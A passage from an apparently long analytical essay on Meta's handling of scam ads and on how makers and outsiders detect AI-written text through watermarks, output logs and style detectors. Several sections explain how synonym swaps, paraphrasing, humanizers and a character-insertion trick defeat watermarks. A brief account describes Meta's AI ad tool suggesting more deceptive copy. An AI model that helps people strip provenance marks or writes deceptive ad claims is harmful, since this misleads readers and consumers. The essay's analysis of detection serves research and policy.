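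Stone replied that this was not misleading, since Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. The removals were real, but they made the library an unreliable measure of how many scam ads remained. If 300 of 10,000 scam ads appear under popular search terms, deleting those 300 removes only 3% of the total, yet a regulator searching those terms would find none. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters article on these tactics, reports that Meta later compiled lists of likely searches for other countries.

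Meta worried that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Without verification, a banned advertiser can return with a new email address. Google had already verified more than 90% of its advertisers, while verified advertisers accounted for 55% of Meta's ad revenue in 2024. Stone later gave a figure of 70%. Meta estimated that verifying everyone would cost about $2 billion and reduce revenue by up to 4.8%. Managers also feared losing income from "Verified for Business", a package that includes a badge and customer support and costs up to $349.99 a month. Income from a separate product did therefore count against stricter enforcement, although that product had nothing to do with generating content.

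Meta's "playbook" for dealing with regulators started a year before an expected law, when Meta would offer voluntary verification and ask for time to see how it worked. After six months it would make verification compulsory for "new and risky" advertisers. If the government still required it for everyone, staff were to ask for an extension. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall regulation and described verification as "not a silver bullet".

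Delaying verification didn't work in Taiwan, where regulators threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit there, and Meta complied. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by up to 29%. Taiwan's government reported falls of 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation, but over a longer period in which it also introduced a scanning system and a reporting portal.

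Some of the harm moved to other countries. When Meta couldn't show an unverified advertiser's ads in Taiwan, its system showed them more often in the other countries the advertiser had chosen, and Meta recovered much of the revenue. The local figures therefore overstate how much fraud the rule prevented worldwide.

### Meta's AI ad tools

Meta's Advantage+ creative tools use AI to produce new versions of an advertiser's text and images. Zuckerberg has talked about generating "like, 4,000 different versions" of an ad and testing which works best. Advertisers come across the tools while placing an ad. To place most ads, they need only a user account, which requires an email address or phone number, a name and a birthdate.

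The best public evidence linking these tools to scams is a test by Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters. In November 2025 he wrote ads offering a return of 10% a week, which is more than 14,000% a year. He told resellers that he wanted to run banned ads, then bought access to accounts through them for $30 or less each. Advantage+ offered ten variants of his ad, some with AI-generated people. One included the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and advertised a steady weekly income from a "proven system". Meta suggested that he approve all ten and let its software direct his budget to the most successful. He refused, partly because the new claims would have broken Reuters' rule against making false statements.

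Meta's review approved his original ads, and more than 20,000 people saw them in a week. The test shows that Advantage+ would write copy more deceptive than the advertiser requested. It doesn't show how Meta's filter would have treated that copy, because he never submitted it. A single trial also can't show how many real scammers use the tool.

Later accusations, which are not findings, add less evidence than their number suggests. The Star's *California county sues Meta over scam ads* (2026) notes that Santa Clara County relied on Reuters' testing for its claim that Meta's AI often assists scammers. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state, which sued in October, alleges that the AI tools sometimes helped scammers.

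The case against Meta mostly concerns revenue from running ads. Reuters mentions no fee for the AI variants, and Meta would profit from them mainly if better ads led advertisers to spend more. Reuters published no figures comparing enforcement against ads made with Advantage+ to enforcement against other ads, so we can't tell whether the filter favours Meta's own tool.

The documents also come from only one company, and its rivals may behave differently even if they earn money the same way. Meta's staff read online forums used by fraudsters and concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google. Propellerfish, a consultancy Meta hired, found that TikTok was stricter with Chinese advertisers and that Google required thorough identity checks. Like Meta, Google sells ads and offers AI tools for making them, so doing both doesn't by itself determine how strict a company will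 be.

### The lawsuits of 2026

A US law known as Section 230 generally protects online services from liability for content that other people create. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes a March 2026 ruling by a federal judge in California in *Bouck v. Meta*, a case brought by investors who had lost money after clicking on ads for a fraudulent stock scheme. The investors alleged that Advantage+ had generated some of the false text and images, and the judge held that Section 230 would not cover material that Meta itself had created. On the same day, he dismissed a similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' ads.

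Meta also argued that software, not a person, had reviewed the ads. The judge called this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman, a law professor, thought the judge had moved too quickly past the question of when a machine's owner "knows" something.

In June the judge dismissed the investors' suit, *Bouck*, as well, because federal law bars state-law class actions like this one over false statements about securities. The investors had overcome Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the false statements, and that same argument brought their case under the bar. Another judge dismissed two similar suits in July. The bar applies only to securities, so it wouldn't obviously stop a case about fake medicines. If other courts adopt the March reasoning, a company that offers a generation tool will be liable for more of the harm from scam ads made with it, and will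 have a reason to filter them more strictly.

Governments and consumer groups have brought broader cases. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, the Consumer Federation of America in April 2026 and Santa Clara County in May. On 22 October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that Meta called that suit "unfounded" and pointed to new anti-fraud tools and wider advertiser verification. Meta also says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Meta scam ad lawsuit alleges company profited billions while misleading users*. Like Google's 99%, that percentage excludes the ads that Meta never caught.

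In another case, Meta argued in September that its terms of service don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* points out that Section 230 could still defeat some of these claims, including Santa Clara's. By the end of 2025, the European Commission had formally asked Meta how it manages the risk of scam ads, and a Commission spokesman told Reuters there were "doubts about compliance".

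The American suits draw heavily on Reuters' reporting, so they don't independently confirm it, but they could produce new evidence. Stanciuc reports that Rhode Island wants penalties, refunds for consumers, the return of Meta's profits from the ads and a court-appointed monitor. With access to Meta's records, a monitor could compare how often ads made with and without Advantage+ break the rules, and how often Meta acts on each kind.

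## Can the maker of a model detect its output better than outsiders can?

A company has to recognise its own tool's output to treat it differently. The maker of a model can often identify unedited text from that model with more certainty than outsiders can, because it has the secret key to any watermark, records of what the model wrote, and samples from new models before their release, which outsiders usually lack. The advantage of the watermark shrinks quickly when somebody rewrites the text, and neither the key nor the records help with text from other companies' models.

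### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it draws one at random. After "The weather today was cold and", it might draw "overcast" or "grey", and most readers wouldn't care which. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a watermark changes the source of this randomness from an ordinary random number generator to a secret key and the last few words. Anyone with the key can later check whether a text's words fit the draws the key would have produced.

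The best-documented scheme is SynthID-Text, which Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024. Google uses it for Gemini, and Anthropic has adopted a version for Claude. In simplified form, it chooses each token like this:

1. A hash function, which turns any input into numbers that look random but are always the same for that input, combines the key with the four preceding tokens.
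2. The resulting numbers give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1. About half the tokens get a 1, and the scores change whenever the preceding tokens change.
3. The software draws two candidates using the model's usual probabilities. The candidate with the higher score wins, and a coin toss breaks ties.
4. The winner becomes the next token.

The published scheme runs a knockout tournament with many rounds and new scores in each, but a single round is enough to show the effect. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, and the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0. If two candidates are drawn, both are "overcast" a quarter of the time, both are "grey" a quarter of the time, and there is one of each half the time. "Overcast" wins every mixed pair, so its probability rises from 50% to 75%.

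After a different sentence the scores might favour "grey" instead, so over many sentences the two words stay equally common and a reader notices nothing. But in 62.5% of cases the chosen word has a score of 1, compared with 50% in text written without the key.

If only one word is possible, both candidates are that word, and the key doesn't affect the choice. Anthropic's example is "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", which has to continue with "Mathematica". Watermarks are therefore weaker in factual text, mathematics and code. They are also weak in text that a model has only proofread, since the model chose only a few of the words.

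To test a text, the detector recalculates each token's score from the key and the four tokens before it, then checks whether there are more 1s than chance would produce. It doesn't need the prompt or have to run the language model, so a check takes very little compute. SynthID's detector can also return "uncertain" instead of a yes or no, according to tianpan.co's *Statistical Watermarking for LLM Output* (2026).

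### A worked example

Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates the count with a paragraph in which eight words could easily have been different. Seven of the eight match the key in the watermarked version, compared with four in an ordinary version. Eight words are too few to tell reliably whether a text is watermarked, because about 3.5% of ordinary texts would also have seven or more matches.

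A longer passage gives a clearer answer. The numbers here are an illustration and don't describe any company's scheme. Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, and each has one score. Without the key, we expect 100 matches, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or 7.07. If the detector counts 128 matches, the passage's score is

*z* = (128 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 4.0

Ordinary text would reach 128 matches only about once in 20,000 passages. A company willing to accept a 1% false positive rate could flag every passage with at least 117 matches. If watermarked tokens match 64% of the time on average, this threshold would catch about 95% of watermarked passages of this length.

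SynthID gives each token several scores, one per round. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* gives the standard deviation of the average score in human text as √(1/(4*mn*)), for *n* tokens and *m* rounds. More rounds therefore reduce the noise, although there is less choice left in the later rounds.

The company can calculate the false positive rate in advance, because each token in text written without the key should match the key's pattern about half the time, whoever wrote it. Repeated phrases complicate the calculation, since the same five tokens always produce the same score. The developer of a style-based detector has to estimate the false positive rate from samples of human writing, which may not resemble the writing the detector is later used to check.

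Now suppose an editor changes a quarter of the words, scattered through the passage. Each token's score depends on that token and the four before it, so it stays the same only if all five are unchanged. The chance of that is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. Each of the other scores has an even chance of being a match, so the expected number of matches falls from 128 to about 107. The passage's score is then 0.9, and the company would catch only about 8% of such passages.

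If the editor had instead replaced the last 50 tokens with a new ending, the first 150 would keep all their scores. The expected score would be about 3.0, and the company would still catch roughly three quarters of these passages. Detection therefore depends on how the edits are spread as well as how many there are.

Longer texts also help, because the score grows with the square root of the length. After the scattered edits, a text would need to be about 3,600 tokens long to bring the average score back to 4, which is possible for a report but not for a product listing.

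### How well OpenAI's watermark works

OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026 to comply with EU rules. At a target false positive rate of 1%, its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token ones (roughly 300 words), according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). Detection rates for mathematics were "substantially lower".

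Editing reduced detection much more than shortening did. According to *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), a Chinese newspaper interview with textGrain's first author, Xiang Li, the detector found 92% of unedited 400-token texts. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms lowered that to 66%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 17%.

The simple test above produces a similar drop if each score depends on three tokens instead of five. With a 1% false positive rate and a starting detection rate of 92%, it predicts detection rates of 65% after the lighter edit and 23% after the heavier one. This doesn't show how textGrain works internally, but it suggests that the drop comes mostly from scoring each word together with its neighbours. A watermark that scored each word alone would survive editing better, but it would favour the same words everywhere, so outsiders could notice and copy it more easily.

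OpenAI also gave up some detectability to keep its answers varied. In some older schemes, the key and the preceding words determine the next word completely, so a model given the same prompt twice may write the same answer twice. textGrain leaves part of each choice random and limits how much of that randomness the watermark can use up. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, work out the cost for long texts. They assume that a share *n*^(−*p*) of the *n* tokens still carries the watermark after editing, and that the model gives a probability of *n*^(−*q*) to everything except its favourite next word. As the text gets longer:

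- in textGrain's basic form, no test can find the watermark if *p* + *q* > 1/2
- in Gumbel-max, an older scheme in which the key settles each choice, no test can find it if 2*p* + *q* > 1

In a 10,000-token text where the most likely token has a 90% probability at each step, *q* = 0.25. Ignoring constant factors, textGrain's watermark must then survive in more than about 10% of the text to be detectable, while Gumbel-max needs only about 3%. These limits apply even to OpenAI, which has the key. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee construct a small example of a scheme that preserves just as much randomness but remains detectable where textGrain isn't, so textGrain's lower detectability comes from its particular design.

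The companies' own comparisons don't settle which watermark is best, because each company found its own scheme at least as good as the others. OpenAI reported that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it tested, including SynthID, but published no figures for this comparison. In December 2026, Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* presented a scheme that detected 91–95% of 256-token responses at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a higher rate than SynthID-Text or textGrain achieved when each scheme reduced the variety of answers by the same amount.

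Mistral's tests also show that someone with a watermark's key can still miss text that a better detector would catch. Mistral's new detector found more of the responses watermarked with another scheme, TextSeal, than TextSeal's official detector did on the same text. A watermark's published detection rate therefore depends partly on the detector, and may improve without any change to the generated text.

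OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". The figures support that description for edited text, but they show better detection when somebody copies several paragraphs from a chatbot and pastes them elsewhere unchanged, which is probably how a lot of low-effort content gets published.

### Matching text against stored output

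A maker can also keep a copy of everything its model writes and compare suspicious text with those copies. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) lists this kind of logging as a separate method from watermarking. Logging doesn't require changing how the model chooses words.

In 2023, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues trained a model to paraphrase AI text. Paraphrasing reduced the detection rate of DetectGPT, a detector that works without a key, from 70% to under 5% at a 1% false positive rate. They also built a database of 15 million model outputs and searched it for the entry closest in meaning to each paraphrased passage. The search found 80–97% of the paraphrases and wrongly matched 1% of human-written texts.

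Logs can detect paraphrased text much better than a watermark can because a paraphrase changes the words but keeps most of the meaning. The main doubt is whether this works at scale. A service that writes a billion replies a day produces 15 million in about 22 minutes. A larger database contains more near-matches for any human text, so the company would need a stricter standard for a match and would miss more paraphrases. Common content is also a problem, since thousands of people may have asked for a polite email declining a meeting, and one that a person writes from scratch will resemble many stored replies.

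Storing past outputs so that they can be recognised later poses a considerable risk to users' privacy. The company has to keep medical letters, legal drafts and private messages for as long as it wants to recognise them, and it can no longer match any that it deletes at a user's request. Storing a numerical summary of each text's meaning is safer than storing the text, but a summary detailed enough to recognise a paraphrase also reveals what the text was about.

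Searching a company's records of its model's output can also leak information. An employer who has received an anonymous complaint could check whether somebody wrote it with a particular chatbot, and a match would reveal something about the author even if the company never named anyone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions* suggests guidance on how companies could let search engines index the records of their free models. That would give outsiders the maker's advantage in detection, but it would also expose many more conversations. A watermark avoids this exposure because the detector needs only the text and the key. Anthropic's watermark also contains nothing that identifies a user.

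An integrated company has a simpler option when content never leaves its systems. If an advertiser makes an image with Google's tool and submits it to Google Ads, Google can record internally where the image came from, so it doesn't have to detect anything. The same is true of an email that a provider's assistant drafts in the provider's own app, at least until the sender edits it. In these cases the company has an almost total advantage over an outsider, and it needs to record only each item's origin, not keep a searchable archive of every conversation.

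### Detectors that work without a key

After-the-fact detectors look for stylistic patterns. Anthropic gives the example of Claude-like models' frequent use of the word "quietly". A commercial detector learns thousands of such patterns from examples of human and AI writing, so early access to a new model should make its output easier to detect.

Jabarian and Imas ran what is still the most careful independent test of these detectors. All their human passages date from before 2020, so AI can't have written them. The ranges in this table cover six genres (news, blogs, product reviews, restaurant reviews, novels and résumés). The ranges for misses also cover the four AI models that wrote the matching passages.

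| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed | AI passages missed after the humanizer StealthGPT rewrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | Almost none of the longer ones, slightly more of the short ones |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | About 5% of the longer ones, up to 21% of the short ones |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | About half or more in most categories |
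| RoBERTa (open-source) | 31–78% | 0.5–51% | High throughout |

These rates make the detectors look somewhat better than they would in practice, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same passages they measured errors on. A user has to set the threshold before knowing which passages are AI-generated.

RoBERTa's developers trained it on text from GPT-2, a 2019 model, and it was useless against the models of 2025. Originality.ai fell behind less severely. At a fixed threshold of 0.1, it missed 30% of Claude Opus 4's text but only 1.5% of the text from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. It still scored nearly all of Opus's novel passages above the human ones, and when Jabarian and Imas lowered the threshold for novels to 0.003, its miss rate on them fell to 0.2%. Originality.ai had picked up the difference in style, but its scores for the new model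 were much lower than a user would expect.

A maker could correct this before release by running its detector on the new model's output and adjusting the threshold. But the advantage may not last long. Pangram missed 3% or less of Claude Opus 4's text at every threshold Jabarian and Imas tried, and Anthropic had released that model only about three months before they published their results. An outsider can also buy access on the day of release and generate as many samples as it can afford.

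Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages at thresholds of 0.5 and above. That is a good result, but with a sample of this size, it is also consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 0.15%, even for similar texts. At that rate, a platform that screened 10 million human-written items a day would wrongly flag 15,000 of them.

Detectors may misclassify unusual writing more often than average. In *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick*, Brinsa (2026) reports running Melville's 1851 novel through Pangram in blocks, with 44% of the book landing on the AI side. This is hard to reconcile with Jabarian and Imas, who tested Pangram on 1,000 excerpts from older novels and found no false positives at its best threshold. One consultant's informal test of one book is much weaker evidence than theirs, and Pangram may have changed between the two tests. But a properly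 calibrated watermark detector could not produce such a result, because the novel was written without the watermark's key.

Outside detectors have an advantage on very short texts. Pangram missed 0 to 7% of passages under 50 words in most categories. It did worse on some of the news items, though there seem to have been only nine per model. In our worked example, a 50-word passage would have an expected watermark score of about 2.3, right at the threshold for a 1% false positive rate, so the company would miss around half of such passages. United Nations University notes that the EU's Code of Practice on marking AI content leaves out text under 200 tokens, an exemption that would cover many reviews, ads and emails.

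Commercial detectors also cost more to run than watermark checks, which take little more than arithmetic. Jabarian and Imas put Pangram's average price at $0.0016 per short passage, the lowest of the three commercial products. At that price, screening 10 million short passages a day would cost $16,000 daily.

Pangram's strong result against StealthGPT shows that a detector can withstand one humanizer, but it may still fail against others. In the 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues, four established detectors missed at least 80% of the passages rewritten by a different humanizer.

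No published test has compared a maker's watermark with outside detectors on the same rewritten passages. OpenAI's 17% figure comes from text with synonyms swapped, while Jabarian and Imas used a commercial humanizer. Humanizers are often AI models themselves, and they can destroy the original watermark but leave the text with an AI-like style, so an outsider might catch passages that the maker misses. If a person rewrote the text by hand, both the maker and the outsider might miss it.

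### Is there a limit to detection?

AI models learn to imitate human writing, so their text might eventually become impossible to tell apart from it. Vinu Sadasivan and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in 2023, in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* The theorem uses two quantities. The first is the total variation distance, *TV*, between human and AI text, which is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. The second is the AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. For every possible detector,

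AUROC ≤ ½ + *TV* − *TV*²/2

The formula follows from the definition of *TV*, which is the largest amount by which any detector's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate. A detector with a false positive rate of *x* therefore catches at most a fraction *x* + *TV* of AI texts, or all of them if *x* + *TV* is greater than 1. Averaging this maximum over all values of *x* from 0 to 1 gives the maximum AUROC. If *TV* is 0.1, the AUROC can't exceed 0.595, and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 11% of AI texts.

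Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied the same year, in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, that a detector often has more than one sample to judge. A small difference between two sources becomes clear after enough samples, just as a slightly unfair coin can be identified after enough tosses. The number of independent samples needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/*TV*², so halving the difference between human and AI writing roughly quadruples it, but detection remains possible as long as there is any difference. With a *TV* of 0.1 per passage, 500 independent passages from one source would be enough for an ideal detector to reach an AUROC above 0.95.

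Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on how much text from the same source is available. A teacher may have only one essay to examine, and its sentences aren't independent samples because they share a topic and an author. But a marketplace can examine a seller's 500 listings together, and an email provider can examine everything an account has sent. That gives a platform an information advantage even over the model's maker, if the two are different companies. Pooling an account's text works less well when the account mixes human and AI writing, and hardly at all when someone opens a new account for each message.

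Neither theorem gives the size of *TV* for real models, but we can roughly estimate it by running the formula backwards. Pangram's lowest AUROC in any genre was 0.998 for passages of ordinary length, which is possible only if *TV* was at least 0.93. So in mid-2025 the theoretical limit was far from restricting detection of text that models wrote in their usual way. Developers have no strong commercial reason to make their models write exactly like the average person, since users mostly want clear and correct text. But rewriting the text or prompting for an unusual style can greatly reduce *TV*.

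Sadasivan's theorem limits what a detector can learn from the text alone, but a detector with the watermark key examines the text and the key together. Even if a model imitated human writing perfectly, so that the *TV* for outsiders was 0, its maker could still find 128 matches where chance would produce 100. The maker's advantage should therefore grow as AI writing becomes more human-like. But it lasts only while enough of the original words remain, and the limits that Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee derive for textGrain are the equivalent of Sadasivan's theorem for a detector with the key.

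### Text from other companies' models

A maker's watermark detector can't recognise a rival's output. If another company's model writes 200 tokens using a different key, and the first company recalculates the scores with its own key, each token has a 50% chance of matching. The first company therefore counts about 100 matches, the same as for human-written text. Anthropic acknowledges that its key can't show whether a different AI wrote a text, or confirm that a human did. A maker's logs can't establish either of these things.

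A maker can also miss unedited text from its own model. OpenAI watermarks text for customers who use its models through their own software only if they turn the watermark on, and it doesn't watermark ChatGPT's text by default outside the EU. A company that publishes a model's weights has even less control, because anyone who runs the model also controls the software that picks each token and can leave the watermark out.

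A positive watermark result shows that the model probably produced some of the words, but not whether it wrote the whole text or heavily edited somebody's draft. A translation by Claude carries the watermark throughout, even if a person wrote the original, because Claude generated every word of the translation.

For a platform, these gaps can matter more than the watermark's precision. Suppose it receives 3,000 AI-written items, 1,000 from its own tool and 2,000 from rivals' tools. A watermark detector that finds 80% of the output from the platform's own tool catches 800 items, or 27% of the total. An after-the-fact detector that finds 60% of every model's output catches 1,800.

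If the platform filtered by watermark alone, it would penalise only its own customers, who could avoid this by switching to a rival's tool. If it ran both detectors and their misses were independent, it would catch 92% of the items from its own tool and 60% of those from other tools. To treat everyone equally, the platform would have to ignore its watermark, relax the rules for its own output or get access to its rivals' detectors.

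## Do companies that sell AI writing let others detect it?

OpenAI and Anthropic let only selected organisations use the detectors for their text watermarks. As of December 2026, most teachers and businesses who suspect that a text came from ChatGPT or Claude still can't check with the company behind it. Testing for a watermark requires its key, so outsiders depend on the maker to run the test or share a tool. OpenAI had a working watermark for about three years before it used one, partly because of the risk of losing customers.

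### OpenAI's first detector

OpenAI released a free detector in January 2023, two months after it launched ChatGPT. The detector was a classifier, a model trained to sort texts into categories, and it relied only on style. In OpenAI's evaluation, it labelled 26% of AI-written texts and 9% of human-written texts as likely AI-written, DIGIT reported. It was especially unreliable on texts of 1,000 characters or fewer, and OpenAI warned people not to base decisions mainly on its results.

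If a school had run 1,000 essays through OpenAI's classifier, 200 of them written by AI, it would have flagged 52 of the AI essays and 72 of the human ones. Most of the students flagged would have been innocent. OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy". These error rates are enough to explain the decision without a commercial motive.

Why OpenAI never replaced it is harder to explain. Detection by style improved a great deal, and the commercial products that Jabarian and Imas had tested by 2025 missed few AI passages and wrongly flagged very few human ones. OpenAI could train a detector on its new models' output before any of those vendors saw it, but it hasn't offered the public another text detector.

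### The watermark OpenAI held back

By about the time it withdrew the classifier, OpenAI had a much more accurate method. In *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, Deepa Seetharaman and Matt Barnum (2024) of The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had argued internally about a text watermark for roughly two years and had had one ready for about a year. According to internal documents, the watermark was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. We can't compare this directly with the 80–95% OpenAI later published for textGrain, because the older figure comes without a text length or a false positive rate.

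The Journal also described two surveys from April 2023. In one, people around the world favoured a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. In the other, nearly 30% of the ChatGPT users OpenAI surveyed said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival product didn't. When OpenAI staff met again in June 2024, they agreed the watermark worked well. But they were still worried by the user survey, and they decided to look into other methods that users might mind less.

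People can use ChatGPT less without leaving it. If 30% of users each cut their use by a quarter, total use would fall by 7.5%. Survey respondents may also exaggerate how strongly they would react. Still, a company competing for users would take a fall of even a few per cent seriously.

The survey question also assumed that a rival had no watermark. Suppose two companies have 100 users each, and ten of each company's users would leave if it added a watermark and the other didn't. If only one company adds a watermark, it ends up with 90 users and its rival with 110, but if both add one, each keeps 100. Both companies might accept that outcome, but neither wants to be the first to add a watermark.

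### OpenAI's other objections

OpenAI gave different reasons in public. In an August 2024 update to a blog post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*, it said that its watermark was highly accurate and survived limited paraphrasing, but that people could easily defeat it by translating the text or having another model reword it. Users could also ask ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words, then delete those characters themselves. That trick works against watermarks that score each token together with the ones before it, because deleting the characters changes almost every token's neighbours.

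In later tests of textGrain, replacing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%, which supports OpenAI's point about circumvention. But OpenAI didn't apply the same standard to images. In 2024, it began attaching Content Credentials, a signed note in the file, to its images. These notes can disappear when somebody takes a screenshot or resizes the picture, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI released them anyway and added a sturdier watermark in May 2026. A text watermark that catches only people who copy and paste without editing would have been useful in a similar way.

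A more serious objection is that detection could lead to false accusations, which 69% of ChatGPT users in OpenAI's survey expected. A watermark's owner can set a low false positive rate in advance, but an accusation can be unfair even when the detector is right. Claude's translations carry its watermark, so a student who had Claude translate their own essay could be accused of not writing it. But withholding the watermark didn't protect students from accusations, because schools could buy detectors that judge style.

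OpenAI also feared that a watermark would stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. Style-based detectors can wrongly flag what these people write themselves. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English test, and on average the detectors flagged 61% of them as AI-generated. A watermark wouldn't cause that error, because it doesn't respond to simple vocabulary. But it would mark the work of a researcher who thinks in Korean and uses ChatGPT to put the argument into English, while a native speaker with the same idea might not need the help.

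I think these objections are better reasons to control the detector than to have no watermark. OpenAI now deals with them by limiting who may use the detector, which it could probably have done in 2023. That limit would have disappointed many of the teachers who wanted the detector, but researchers could have measured how much AI text was circulating and how often the detector was wrong.

### The EU's marking duty

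Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-made, "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty covers text as well as images, audio and video. It has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December, as the European Commission (2026) confirmed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

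The Act makes an exception for AI that only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user put in. A spelling checker therefore doesn't have to mark the documents it corrects. Many products that rewrite sentences do more than correct spelling but less than write the whole text, so their makers have a reason to argue for a broad reading of "standard editing".

The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can rely on the code to show that they comply with Article 50, while others must convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the Commission.

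Signatories to the Code must watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens and provide a free detection tool. The general public should normally be able to use the tool if they may come across the AI system's output. But companies may restrict text detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need, because text watermarks are less reliable and may mislead people who don't know how to read the results. This exception lasts only until better methods become available.

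The Code's examples of such experts are regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations, civil society groups and "trusted flaggers" (bodies that report illegal content to platforms). It doesn't mention email providers, marketplaces or search engines. The list is open-ended, so a platform could argue that it qualifies. The Code also encourages companies to build their detectors into platforms. But a company that wants to filter its rivals' AI text as thoroughly as its own has no clear right to the tools it would need.

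Even with access, a platform would have to query each company's detector separately. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the final Code requires companies to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can use a standard way of sending queries, a public signpost in the content that points to the right detector, a jointly run detector, or another equally effective method.

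A platform that checks text for several companies' watermarks would need a stricter threshold for each test. If it runs ten tests, and each wrongly flags 1% of human texts independently of the others, about 9.6% of human texts would be flagged at least once. To keep the total below 1%, each test would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, which would make it miss more AI text.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI responded

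Anthropic signed the Code in July 2026 and put watermarks in the text of every Claude model launched from 2 August onwards. It has since added them to many older models. The watermark applies worldwide, including in products that other companies build on Claude, and customers have "no way to turn it off", according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. But Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that some older models may not carry it reliably if a developer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are.

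Anthropic may not always watermark everywhere. It says it does so now because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region, and it is still considering other approaches.

OpenAI publicly supported the Code and announced on 5 October that it would watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex for eligible users in the EU over the following weeks. Developers anywhere in the world can turn on the watermark for some models in its programming interface (API), but it is off by default. Rijo reports that OpenAI wants customers to decide how watermarking fits their own legal duties.

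| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text watermark is on by default | Worldwide, on supported models | The EU, in ChatGPT and Codex |
| Developers who build on the model | On, with no option to switch it off | Off unless the developer switches it on |
| Who may use the text detector | Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, plus selected businesses that must check their own Claude output | Researchers and expert organisations that apply and win approval case by case |
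| What anyone can check | Files that carry Claude's Content Credentials | Images and audio from OpenAI's tools |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives marketplaces or email providers a general right to screen incoming text. Anthropic's arrangement for businesses is meant for checking text they produced with Claude, though the company plans to widen access to its detector over time. OpenAI keeps its text detector off the public web because of missed watermarks and false positives, but it plans to release the technology as open source. Other companies could then watermark their own text, but they couldn't check OpenAI's without its key or detector.

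OpenAI's regional default also limits what its detector can find. If a fifth of the ChatGPT text on a website is unedited text from EU users, a detector that catches 95% of watermarked passages will find only 19% of all the ChatGPT text on the site. Even with full access to the detector, a French regulator could miss nearly all the ChatGPT text that Americans post there.

Anthropic watermarked text worldwide while one of its main rivals didn't, a risk that OpenAI had avoided. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, links to a Business Insider report about Claude users cancelling their subscriptions over the watermark. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, mentions a developer who released a tool that he says removes it. These reactions fit the 2023 survey, but we can't tell from them how many people left. A better test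 would compare how usage of Claude and ChatGPT changed outside the EU after August, though new models would complicate that comparison too.

### Why California's law leaves out text

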